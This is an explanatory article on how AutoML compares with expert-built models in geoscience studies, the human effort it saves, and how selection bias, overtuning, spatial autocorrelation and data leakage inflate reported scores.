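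The slope-stability study has the least rigorous comparison. Ma and colleagues collected 627 cases from earlier publications, trained 8,208 models on them, and compared the best model with scores that other teams had reported for their own, smaller datasets. The closest score, an AUC of 0.967, came from a study of 148 slopes. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, because one set of slopes may be easier to classify than another. The comparison sensibly left out datasets of under 100 cases, including one of only 32 slopes for which an earlier neural network had classified every test slope correctly. Rerunning the older methods on the new data would have been a fairer test.

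It also left out limit equilibrium, the method engineers routinely use to calculate the stability of such a slope. This method compares the forces driving the soil downhill with the strength resisting them. The standard versions need the same six inputs that the AutoML model received: the unit weight, cohesion and friction angle of the soil, the height and angle of the slope, and the water pressure in the pores. Ma and colleagues checked their model against one reference slope, and it correctly predicted that the slope would fail. They did not report how well limit equilibrium performs on the 627 cases, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether machine learning improves on it.

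The Guerrero study has the same weakness, because it compared AutoML with published models of other regions. Much of its expertise also went into the automated models, so the study is evidence for AutoML working with domain experts. Three people mapped the landslides from satellite imagery. The team then used expert judgement to group 47 geological units into seven classes according to how they affect landslides. It also calculated the density of faults and other linear features, which was one of the most important inputs. Bruzón and colleagues credit this knowledge of the region and its landslides for much of their success, and say that AutoML left them more time for this work.

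### The one network built by an expert

The Volve study comes closest to comparing an automated model with one tuned by a person. With an expert's help, Nikitin and colleagues labelled image slices from a three-dimensional seismic survey as showing a potential oil reservoir or not. An expert had also built a convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, as the baseline. The automatic search found a network that raised validation accuracy from 0.858 to 0.954 and AUC from 0.876 to 0.953.

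That is a large gain, but it comes from little data. The team split 450 images into 290 for training, 130 for validation and 30 for testing. It then added rotated and distorted copies, which brought the training set to 1,700 images and the validation set to 300. The paper reports training and validation scores for the two networks, but no test scores. Many of the 300 validation images are altered copies, so they are less varied than 300 separate images would be.

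The paper does not report how much effort went into the expert's network. The automatic version had two more convolutional layers, two more pooling layers (which shrink the image between steps) and a dropout layer, which switches off parts of the network at random during training to reduce memorising. These are all ordinary options that a person could have tried, but the expert may have stopped after building a sensible first version.

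The automated network's precision rose from 0.850 to 0.907, but its recall fell from 0.930 to 0.907, so it missed a slightly larger share of the slices that showed a reservoir. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed reservoir costs compared with a false lead. Nikitin and colleagues add that the network recognised single reservoirs of simple shape reasonably well, but not long or uneven ones.

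For the harder task of outlining the reservoir, the same team used U-Net, an existing network designed by human researchers, instead of searching for one automatically. The team trained it on one rock formation and validated it on another, which is a stricter test than mixing slices from both. The network labelled 98.2% of pixels correctly, but the overlap between the predicted and true areas averaged only 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

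### Where automation did worse

The results for oil production forecasts from Volve are more mixed. FEDOT was compared with a capacitance-resistance model, which is a simplified physical model of how injecting fluid into some wells affects the output of others, and with a random forest trained on past production. FEDOT built a hybrid that used the physical model's forecast as one of its inputs.

The hybrid had a lower error than the physical model in all five wells. It beat the random forest in only two, but by a clear margin (184 against 269 cubic metres in one well and 408 against 529 in the other). Two of its three losses were by no more than two cubic metres, and the third was 108 against 96. Its average error over the five wells was about 254 cubic metres, against 293 for the random forest, so it was the better choice overall, though not reliably better for any particular well. Nikitin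 and colleagues attribute the losses to the small dataset and highly variable production, and conclude that AutoML needs to become more robust.

The physical model was a weak baseline too. The paper says such models rarely give high-quality results without a domain expert to choose how to fit them to past production and how to prepare the data. Here a program fitted the model using a standard optimisation method. The available data also came from late in the field's life, which may have suited the model poorly. An engineer who knew Volve might have got better results from it.

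For bitumen content in the Athabasca wells, AutoML had a slightly lower adjusted R² than default gradient boosting, but also a lower mean absolute error (0.28% against 0.53%). R² gives extra weight to large errors, so the automated model seems to have been closer on most samples and further off on a few. The paper's root-mean-square errors for shale volume don't help decide which model was better, because they are smaller than its mean absolute errors, which is impossible on the same scale. There were few bitumen samples, so even a broad search had little data to use.

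Automated tools can have a larger weakness on specialised tasks. Wąsala and colleagues report that Arp and colleagues tried to use Auto-sklearn to fill in the parts of satellite images hidden by clouds. The clear pixels around a gap help predict what is missing, but their number varies, and Auto-sklearn needs a table with a fixed number of columns. It therefore had to work without those pixels, and its models predicted roughly the average of their inputs. Arp and colleagues designed a method that passes values in from neighbouring pixels, and then tuned its settings automatically.

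In a study of underground carbon storage, AutoML performed worse than neural networks tuned by hand. Chen and colleagues found that soil water models built with the AutoML tool H2O violated physical conservation laws.

However, in a 2025 study of tomato yields cited by Wąsala and colleagues, Darra and colleagues found that automatically generated features could give more accurate predictions than features designed by specialists. They compared vegetation indices, which are ratios of satellite measurements designed to track plant health, with principal component analysis, which automatically combines the measurements into new features. The automatic features are harder to interpret.

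### Why a survey of the field is more cautious

Wąsala and colleagues conclude that automated pipelines can do worse in real use than approaches designed by experts, because AutoML libraries do not use domain knowledge when they search. This can be true even though the scores above are mostly favourable.

The survey's conclusion is a judgement based on how the tools work and on cases such as the cloud images. The survey does not pool the scores of AutoML and expert models or count how often each did better, so it cannot show how often AutoML underperforms. Its conclusion is also mainly about real use, whereas the favourable studies mostly tested models on held-back examples from the same dataset. An automated model can do better than an expert's on those examples and worse in a new region.

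Wąsala and colleagues note that machine-learning models in general, including those tuned by people, tend to fail when they have to extrapolate. An expert has an advantage if she tests the model under the conditions in which people will use it, but not if she only adjusts hyperparameters on a random split of the data.

Weak baselines explain part of the difference. Wasala and colleagues cite reviews in other fields, including medicine, which found that machine-learning papers often use weak baselines and so reach overly optimistic conclusions. They add that Earth observation studies split their data so differently that even two systems built on the same algorithm are hard to compare. The five papers have these problems too.

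Publication bias probably also explains some of AutoML's reported advantage. According to the survey, studies that apply ready-made AutoML to an environmental problem generally aim to achieve and measure an improvement. A team that finds AutoML no better than its existing model has less reason to write a paper about AutoML. The survey does not measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

The type of task also matters. Apart from the seismic images and the production forecasts, every comparison in the table used a fairly small set of numeric or coded columns, and AutoML developers have built their search spaces around models that do well on this kind of data. But Wąsala and colleagues report that tools such as Auto-sklearn and H2O lose the spatial arrangement of an image, and that the common neural architecture search tools do not directly support finding or outlining objects in one. A researcher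 with a table of slopes can therefore expect more from AutoML than one who wants to outline a reservoir.

Automated tools have improved since these studies. H2O, PyCaret and the 2021 version of FEDOT came before the foundation models that now lead the TabArena rankings. Several of these papers used random splits, as TabArena does, so a current tool would probably score higher on the same datasets. But experts can use the new tools too, so a fair human baseline would also be higher.

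A stronger test would give automated tools and experts the same data, the same held-back region and a similar amount of time. It would let the experts change the labels and features as well as the model. The Italian dataset of 7,360 slopes would be a good place to start, because 11 groups of landslide researchers have already built models on it.

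## How much human work does automation save?

AutoML does most of the work of choosing and tuning a model, but that work is usually a small part of a scientific modelling project. People spend most of their hours working on the data, where automation has made less progress, and they use some of the time they save to check results.

Published figures mostly describe machine time. A tabular foundation model can handle a small table in seconds, the Athabasca search stopped after 400 seconds, and some TPOT searches have run for more than 70 hours. Researchers often measure the computing time of neural architecture search in GPU-days, the number of days the work would take on one graphics processor.

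These run times are a poor measure of human work. A geologist may spend only twenty minutes setting up a 70-hour search and reading its results, but months on the mapping that precedes a 400-second search. Run time does matter when people have to repeat the search. If the geologist discovers after a 70-hour search that some of her landslides are really debris floods, she has to correct the labels and wait another three days. With a two-minute search, she could try several sets of labels in a morning.

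Few geoscience papers measure how many hours people spent. Bruzón and colleagues, for example, credit AutoML with leaving them more time for geological work in Guerrero. The claim is plausible but would be more useful if they had reported the hours.

### Where the hours go

A modelling project involves framing the question, labelling examples, preparing the data, searching for a model, checking the result, and maintaining the model once people rely on it. *AutonoML*, a review of the field (Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys, 2020), placed most AutoML research in model search and a little in data preparation, which it called a "notorious time sink".

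De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Data Science*, cite an estimate that acquiring, organising and preparing data often takes 80% of the human effort in a data analysis project. This is a rough figure for data analysis in general, and geoscience may differ. Still, it limits what a better model search can save. Suppose that a stage takes a share $p$ of the project's hours, a tool removes a fraction $r$ of that work, and people spend an extra share $c$ on setting up the tool and checking its output. The net saving is then

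$$\text{saving} = pr - c$$

In a hypothetical 100-hour project, data preparation takes 80 hours, model search takes 10 and everything else takes 10. Software that removes 90% of the model search saves 9 hours, or 6 if the user spends 3 hours learning to use it and checking its output. Software that removes half of the data preparation saves 40 hours, minus the time spent checking its output.

Even in model search, people could improve on the early tools' results. De Bie and colleagues report that Auto-sklearn clearly beat human experts in one track of a 2015–2016 competition, but experts could then improve considerably on the best automated results by adjusting them by hand. In *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations*, Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 54 academic sources and 108 others, such as technical blogs. They concluded that AutoML tools added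 to people's expertise instead of replacing it, needed skilled users, and covered some stages of a project better than others. Their sources date from 2017 to 2022, before the current foundation models and AI agents.

### Why data preparation is harder to automate

De Bie and colleagues attribute the difference to how precisely people can specify each task. Model search software gets a score after every attempt, but data preparation often has no score to improve because nobody has written down the right answer.

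Cloud masking, which removes satellite image pixels where cloud hides the ground, is a good example. Snow can look like cloud, cloud shadow can look like water, and thin cloud hides the ground only partly. How strict the mask should be also depends on the study. A study that averages vegetation over ten years can discard every doubtful pixel, but one that maps landslides from a single storm may have only a few images from the following weeks and need to keep as much of them as possible.

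Matching data from different satellites raises similar problems, because satellites differ in the wavelengths they record, the size of their pixels and the time they pass overhead. Software can easily convert two map layers to the same grid, but someone has to decide which grid makes sense. If a rainfall layer has cells several kilometres wide, averaging slope over those cells would erase the short, steep bank that failed.

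De Bie and colleagues describe a study of shrubs in the warming tundra. The researchers had to match plant measurements with temperature records by place and date, correct misspelt plant names, and deal with missing entries. They also removed any measurement more than eight standard deviations from the average for its plant group. A computer can apply that rule instantly, but the researchers had to judge how unusual a real shrub can be to choose eight instead of four.

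Labelling is even harder to automate, because an automated search scores its candidate models against the labels and so cannot easily detect errors in them. AutoML would process the Norwegian team's carefully revised storm landslide labels like any other column of data.

### Does someone always have to configure the software?

Liu (2018), in *A Very Brief and Critical Discussion on AutoML*, argued that automation of this kind can reduce expert work but never remove it. Bayesian optimisation can set a model's hyperparameters, but it has settings of its own, such as the acquisition function and the form of the surrogate. Another program can set those, but it too needs configuring. A person still has to configure the outermost layer, however many layers developers add. Liu called such systems "narrow AutoML" and thought that fully automatic machine learning would be close to artificial general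 intelligence.

The argument is right that some human input remains, but it does not show how much. A developer can choose good defaults once, and thousands of users can then keep them. The leading models on TabArena work this way. People configured them, for example by deciding what kinds of artificial tables to train them on, but users did not have to repeat that work. A default that suits most tables can still fail on a particular one, as a strong foundation model did on Neuralk-AI's odd-or-even test, and someone has to notice when that happens.

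Liu also argued that any reduction in expert work requires extra computing. He compared an automatic search with an ideal expert who picks the right settings from experience and trains the model only once. His argument fairly described the search tools of 2018, but it no longer holds for users. AutoGluon, for instance, now trains much faster than it used to and scores higher. However, developers now do part of the computing when they train the foundation models in advance, so the total may not have fallen.

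The user's choice of target, metric and split reflects what the model is for. AI agents can make even these choices, so a person may supply only the data and a request in ordinary language. The agent then has to infer the model's purpose from that request. If the user just asks for a landslide map, the agent has to guess whether people will use it in the valleys the data came from or in a district with no landslide records.

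Some evidence suggests that scientists remain involved after making such requests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The other two-thirds are hard to interpret because the answers may have been good, the scientists may have checked them elsewhere, or they may not have checked them at all.

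### A programme to save geologists' time

The US Geological Survey (USGS) assesses where the country might have undiscovered deposits of critical minerals, such as lithium and cobalt. Graham Lederer of the USGS told DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, that one assessment typically takes two years and covers a single type of deposit. Congress wanted 50 assessments within a few years, according to Cohen's *AI Is Powering the Search for America's Critical Minerals*.

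Much of the delay comes from old maps. The USGS has over 100,000 geologic maps, according to the organisers of the *AI for Critical Mineral Assessment Competition*. Only about 10% were available as georeferenced images, which are matched to real-world coordinates, and only about half of those were fully digitised. The rest were scans of paper.

That competition ran for 12 weeks and tested whether software could do the digitising. Goldman, Lederer and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting data from maps* that the entries placed maps with a median error of 1.1 kilometres. With some help from a user, the entries reached median F1 scores of 0.77 for areas such as rock units, 0.56 for lines such as faults, and 0.35 for point symbols such as mines.

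DARPA and the USGS then launched Critical Mineral Assessments with AI Support (CriticalMAAS). On its *CriticalMAAS* page, DARPA describes the goal as replacing a mostly manual process, done one assessment at a time, with continuous AI-assisted assessments that run in parallel. The programme built tools to extract data from maps and documents, turn geologists' written knowledge of deposits into usable models, and predict where deposits might be. It also developed ways for geologists to correct the output. Unlike classic AutoML, it therefore targeted the stage that seemed to take most of the hours.

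Duan, Gerlek and colleagues (2025), in *DIGMAPPER*, describe the map digitiser that one team handed over to the USGS. It uses a language model to read the legend, then separate neural networks to find rock units, lines and symbols. They grouped their test maps by how well they suited automatic digitisation:

| Map group | Rock units: median F1 | Fault lines: correct / found | Point symbols: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
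| Excellent | 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Good | 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Fair | 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.05 |

"Correct" is roughly the share of extracted lines that match real fault lines on the map, and "found" is the share of real fault lines that the software extracted. For point symbols, the team sorted the maps by F1 score, so that column only shows how widely the results varied.

The output is close to ready for use on clean maps, but only 2 of the 11 maps in the rock-unit test were in the excellent group, and Duan and colleagues say that even good maps need a person to correct the fault lines. The main method for placing maps put 31 of 63 within 100 metres of the correct location, but it was off by at least a kilometre for 24. One rare symbol had only 57 hand-labelled examples, and a model trained on human labels alone found none of these symbols in the test maps. Adding artificial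 examples raised its F1 to 0.13.

The reported speed is also uncertain. Duan and colleagues report processing times of under 25 minutes per map, compared with hours by hand, but their average times for each step add up to about 111 minutes. Running the steps in parallel would not explain the difference, because finding the rock units alone takes 93 minutes. Both figures are machine time and leave out corrections. *A Paradigm Shift in Mouza Map Vectorization* (2024), on digitising maps of land plots, gives an idea of how much corrections can matter. Correcting the software's output took much less time than starting from scratch, but saved at most 50%.

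DARPA reported in January 2025 that hackathons had cut the whole workflow from two years to two and a half days. By then the programme had run a dozen pilot assessments, including reproductions of national assessments for zinc, copper and nickel. However, the two-year and two-and-a-half-day figures do not measure the same thing. The shorter one comes from intensive events where developers and geologists worked together, and it excludes the time spent building the tools. The resulting assessments also still had to meet the USGS's scientific standards and pass peer review.

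The USGS has since used the digitiser on hundreds of maps for real assessments, according to Duan and colleagues. Neither they nor DARPA reports how many staff hours a finished, reviewed assessment now takes. The manual process is still the usual point of comparison. *QueryPlot* (2026), which presents a newer tool for mineral mapping, puts the manual process at two years or more for one deposit type in complex terrain. CriticalMAAS probably saves a lot of time compiling data, but the published evidence does not show that it has cut an assessment from years to days.

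### More time spent checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists about AI tools in general, including language models and specialised scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves 7 hours and uses a quarter of that time for checking still has a net saving of 5 hours and 15 minutes. These figures are based on the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

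The work has also moved to later stages. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted that way over the past two years, for example to experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that the work of checking depends on the field. A mathematician can review a proof at a desk, but in the physical sciences checking a prediction often means doing the experiment. Checking a mineral map is expensive because it requires drilling to find out whether the ore is there.

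A fast answer may not save as much time as it seems to. As Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts, José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist then produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's unpublished one first. Penadés could tell it was correct because his laboratory had already done the work. A team starting with the same list would have saved years of searching for the idea, but would still have had to test it.

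### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

If software does a task for long enough, people may become worse at it, and newcomers may never learn it. This would do little harm for tuning a random forest by hand if software does it better. It would be much worse if people could no longer tell when a landslide map makes no geological sense, because that is how they catch the software's mistakes.

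The evidence that automation erodes skill in scientific modelling is mostly indirect. Jagodnik and colleagues' comparison of landslide maps from Croatia suggests that recognising old landslides takes experience. Young geologists get some of that experience from routine mapping, the kind of work automation is meant to remove. But this only shows how skill could be lost, and correcting a computer's map might teach the same skill.

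By contrast, *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025) argues that AI should take over tasks that experts no longer need to do or are bad at, so that they have more time to reason about how deposits formed. Azevedo and colleagues found that AutoML tools need skilled users, and Liao and colleagues found that scientists intervene more on harder requests. Both findings fit this view, but neither study tested whether people's unaided skill changed after they came to rely on a tool. A direct test would have geologists map the same kind of terrain without software before they adopt it and again a few years later, and compare them with a group that never adopted it.

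## Why can an automated search report a score that is too good?

AutoML software chooses between candidates by their scores, so its choice is only as good as the scoring. Wąsala and colleagues describe two gaps that arise when AutoML's two assumptions about the data fail. The optimisation gap occurs when the labels are too few or too poor to guide the search, which may then fail to distinguish good candidates from bad ones, or may give a model a high score because of a coincidence in the data. The evaluation gap occurs when a high score does not carry over to the conditions of use.

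Having few labels may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans* (2026), AI agents built a model for OpenEarthMap, a land-cover benchmark, using nine labelled image tiles for training and one for choosing between candidates. The average overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 19.0% without labels to 58.9%, slightly above the 57.8% of a standard U-Net trained on the full training set. One tile was apparently enough to pick a good candidate, but a score that is good enough for choosing a model can still greatly overestimate how well that model works.

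### The best of many scores

Suppose that a search tries 100 candidates, and that each of them has a true accuracy of 0.80. On a validation set of 400 points, chance alone makes each score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected score of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + \sigma m_n$$

where $\mu$ is the true accuracy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates $m_n$ is about 2.51, so the winner should show an accuracy of about 0.85. For 1,000 candidates it is about 3.24, which gives 0.865. All the candidates are equally good, so the search has improved nothing, yet it reports a gain of five or six percentage points. This is selection bias.

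Small validation sets inflate the best score more. With 100 points instead of 400, the standard deviation doubles to 0.04, and the best of 100 candidates should score about 0.90.

In practice the effect is smaller, because the software scores all the candidates on the same points and many of them make the same mistakes. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of 100 candidates in the first example would score 0.825. Real candidates also differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine.

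An analyst who tries 20 versions of a model by hand and reports the best validation score has the same problem, but automation makes it easy to try 1,000.

### When more tuning makes the model worse

Selection bias can affect the choice of model as well as its reported score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and tuned a model on every one. The average validation error kept falling during tuning. The true error, which they could calculate because they had designed the data, began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because the tuning was by then mostly fitting quirks of the sample.

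In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) checked how often this happens on real data by reanalysing seven large collections of tuning runs that included both validation and test scores. For each run, they asked whether any setting the software had earlier ranked best so far did better on the test data than its final choice. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely helped. In about 60% of the others, no earlier choice did better than the final one. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test data than the first setting tried, so the user would have been better off not tuning.

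The problem was more common with small datasets and with a single validation split. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to part of the data. For CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, tuned for AUC on 500 rows with one split, their model predicts a validation score about 0.07 better than the test score. Using five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead would reduce that gap by about 0.03, and so would having 5,000 rows. Many landslide datasets have closer to 500 rows than 5,000.

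Validation scores were more inflated in some early AutoML systems than in others. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020) found that Auto-WEKA scored clearly better in validation than on test data, but HEAD-DT, which automatically designs decision-tree algorithms, did not. Thornton and colleagues had anticipated overfitting when they built Auto-WEKA, and kept 30% of the training data out of the search to measure it. Auto-WEKA did best on all 11 of their largest datasets, which they attributed to a lower risk of overfitting on large datasets.

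Choices about data processing can inflate a score just as hyperparameter choices can, according to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), which adds that researchers have not agreed on a remedy. Repeated cross-validation is a sensible default, but it takes more computing.

### How to get an honest score

The simplest protection is a test set that nobody uses until the search is over, and then only to measure the final model. If a team tries three AutoML systems and reports the one with the highest test score, the test set has become another validation set. Holding out a test set also leaves fewer examples for training, which hurts when the dataset has only a few hundred landslides.

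Nested cross-validation uses all the data for both purposes:

1. Divide the data into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four, using inner folds to score the candidates.
3. Train the winner on those four folds and score it on the one set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the final model.

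The five searches may choose different models, so the average measures how well the search procedure works, not how well any one model does. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidates and three inner folds, a single search trains 300 models, and the full procedure trains about 1,800.

Cawley and Talbot measured what happens without this precaution. They tuned a method with only two hyperparameters on 13 datasets, either once on all the data or separately within each outer fold. Tuning on all the data made the error look lower on all 13 datasets. The difference was usually small, but on one dataset the error appeared to be 26.3% instead of 27.5%. The real differences between competing methods are often no larger than this.

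In another experiment, they compared three methods that were practically tied in a fair test. They then rescored one of them using a popular shortcut, in which all the test rounds share one set of tuned hyperparameters. That method now appeared significantly better than the other two.

A comparison between AutoML and an expert can go wrong in the same way. The Volve study gave only validation scores for its automated and expert-built networks. Suppose the search had tried 100 networks that were no better than the expert's, each with a true accuracy of 0.858 and independent errors. The best of them would score about 0.935 on average on the 130 original validation images. The automated network scored 0.954. In reality the networks' errors must have overlapped a lot, so selection probably explains much less of the gain than this example suggests, but only test scores could show how much.

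### When the test points are next door

A test set can be too easy even if nobody has used it to train or choose a model. Suppose a storm sets off 20 landslides in one valley. A random 80/20 split puts about 16 of them in the training data and 4 in the test data. Those four have almost the same rock, rainfall and vegetation as the other 16, so a flexible model can find them by learning what that valley looks like. Nested cross-validation with random folds does not help, because the outer test folds also contain many landslides that are close to ones in the training data.

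Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give the example of a lizard that spread gradually from one island to the next. Nearby islands have similar climates, so a model will use climate to predict where the lizard lives, even if climate doesn't affect the lizard. The predictions may be accurate within the archipelago but useless elsewhere.

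Spatial cross-validation keeps test points away from training points. The usual method divides the map into blocks and holds out whole blocks at a time. Another method holds out one point at a time and drops every training point within a set distance of it.

Roberts and colleagues tested random splits, blocks and buffers on 100 artificial landscapes, where they could measure a model's true error by applying it to the other 99. Random splits underestimated the error, while blocks and buffers came much closer. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors resembled each other.

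Holding out regions can also change which model wins. With random folds, the three invented candidates from earlier had mean losses of 0.22 (shallow forest), 0.23 (deep forest) and 0.24 (logistic regression), so the software chose the shallow forest. Suppose that the software now holds out whole regions instead:

| Candidate | Mean loss with whole regions held out |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.30 |
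| Shallow forest | 0.34 |
| Deep forest | 0.41 |

Logistic regression goes from last to first. The deep forest loses the most accuracy because it can memorise the most local detail, which doesn't help in a new region. Someone who relied on the random folds would expect the shallow forest to be wrong 22% of the time in a new region, but it would be wrong 34% of the time. Four percentage points of that error come from choosing the wrong model, and a more accurate score for the shallow forest would not remove them.

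### How large the gap is

According to Wąsala and colleagues, studies have found differences of up to 40% between random and spatial splits. The first three rows below are ecology examples cited in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026). *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), which predicted fine-particle air pollution between sensors, is the source of the fourth.

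| What the model predicts | Metric | Random split | Spatial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest biomass, central Africa | R² | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Soil nematode abundance, worldwide | R² | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Leaf area per unit of mass, worldwide | R² | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Fine-particle air pollution | Correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The size of the gap depends on the data and on how far the test points are from the training points. In the Norwegian landslide study, large blocks lowered the AUC much more than smaller ones did.

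Less evidence is available on how often the choice of folds changes which model scores best. Roberts and colleagues simulated a trait in related species, which resemble each other much as neighbouring places do. Selecting models with random folds gave the right form of model in no more than 18% of runs and tended to favour one that was too complex. The best method was right in 60% of runs, and blocked folds also did well. In the air pollution study, however, spatial folds worsened every model's score without changing the conclusions about which models were better. Wąsala and colleagues say that few researchers have studied how the choice of folds affects AutoML for Earth observation, so it is unclear how often random folds lead the software to choose a worse model.

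### Can spatial tests be too harsh?

The gaps in the table show that the two kinds of split give different scores, but not which score is closer to the truth. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial cross-validation can greatly underestimate a map's accuracy.

One study treated an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon as the truth, drew 500 points from it, trained a random forest on them and predicted the rest of the map. Having the whole map made it possible to compare each estimate of the error with the actual error. The study did this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points. When the points were spread evenly or at random, ordinary cross-validation with random folds estimated the error nearly correctly. When the points were clustered, it underestimated the error. The two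 spatial cross-validation methods overestimated the error in all three cases.

Spatial cross-validation can underestimate a map's accuracy, which is an average over the whole map. If training points cover the area well, most of the map is close to one of them, but spatial cross-validation tests only places far from the training data. Holding out a whole region can also remove every example of its climate or soil, which forces the model to extrapolate when it would not have to in use. Roberts and colleagues warned about this forced extrapolation.

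Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing the map on a probability sample instead, which is a set of new points drawn at random, with every place on the map having a known, non-zero chance of selection. In their simulation, this method estimated the map's error correctly on average, however clustered the training points were. It requires no assumptions about how similar nearby places are. But someone has to visit the points, and a random point in the Amazon may be several days from the nearest road.

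Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, replied that the data behind global maps are far from a random sample. They come from merged databases, with dense clusters in Europe and North America and large gaps elsewhere. Random folds give overly optimistic scores for such data, as Wadoux and colleagues' own simulation showed. Meyer and Pebesma argue that the test should resemble the task the model will be used for. They add that this is sometimes impossible, because if all the data come from one cluster, no split can show how well the model performs far from it.

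Linnenbrink and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. First, they calculate how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point. Then they choose folds so that the distances between held-out points and training points follow roughly the same distribution. The folds end up nearly random if the training points cover the map well, and more like blocks if there are large gaps.

They reran the Amazon simulation with four arrangements of training points. The matched folds gave reliable estimates in three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict for a separate region, and every type of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, underestimated the error. The team helped develop the matched-fold method, so independent tests would be useful, but the code is public.

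*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) takes a simpler approach and reports both random and spatial results as bounds on the true performance. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone, but the fourth arrangement in the Amazon simulation shows that the true performance can be worse than both.

Both sides prefer a probability sample, and both accept that random folds overstate a model's accuracy when its training data are clustered. Much of their remaining disagreement is over whether to measure how accurate a map is on average or how well a model does far from its training data. An AutoML user has to decide which of these matters before the search starts, because the folds used to estimate accuracy also determine which model the software picks.

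### Other ways for answers to leak

Test points that neighbour training points are one form of data leakage, in which a model is developed using information it will not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of satellite imaging found training and test data that were not independent in all 17 papers it examined. The list also includes papers in ecology and mining.

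We cannot use these figures to estimate the share of all papers that have leakage, because the list collects reviews that found errors. A paper with leakage may still reach a correct conclusion, but its evidence is weaker than it appears.

Some leaks come from processing the data before splitting it. If a researcher fills in missing values using the whole table, or picks the features that best predict the label across all rows, the test rows have already influenced the model. Good AutoML software can prevent this by repeating every step inside each fold, which people often forget to do. However, it can only repeat the steps it controls, not any cleaning or filtering that someone has already done.

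Leaks can also come from features measured after the event. The Norwegian team found its landslides mainly by looking for lost vegetation in satellite images taken after the storm. A model given vegetation loss as a feature could find those landslides almost perfectly, but nobody has that information before the next storm. An automated search would most likely favour this feature, since it raises the score in every fold. Spatial folds would not expose the leak, because vegetation loss marks landslides in every valley, so a person has to notice that the measurement came after the event.

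Leakage can also create a false advantage for complex models. Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies that predicted civil wars and found leakage in all four that reported machine learning beating logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. They had to examine the code and data to find the errors, because none could be detected by reading the papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations in the years before anyone discovered its leakage.

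### Rare events and balanced test sets

Wąsala and colleagues describe another problem that particularly affects rare events. Researchers often build datasets with equal numbers of "landslide" and "no landslide" points, as the Norwegian team did. This can help with training, but if the test set is also balanced, it has a far higher proportion of landslides than the real landscape.

Suppose a model finds 90% of landslide cells and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. The table compares a balanced test set with a map of a million cells, where one in 1,000 has a landslide.

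| | Balanced test set | Real map |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide cells | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other cells | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Landslides found | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 100 | 99,900 |
| Precision (the metric) | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The model is the same in both columns, but on the real map fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is correct. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

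where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of cells that have a landslide.

Accuracy is 0.90 in both columns, so it does not reveal the problem. On the real map, a model that always predicted "no landslide" would have an accuracy of 0.999. AUC does not change either, since it depends only on how the model ranks landslide cells against other cells. AUC is therefore reasonable for a map that only ranks ground from safer to more dangerous, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to close a road, where the number of false alarms matters a lot.

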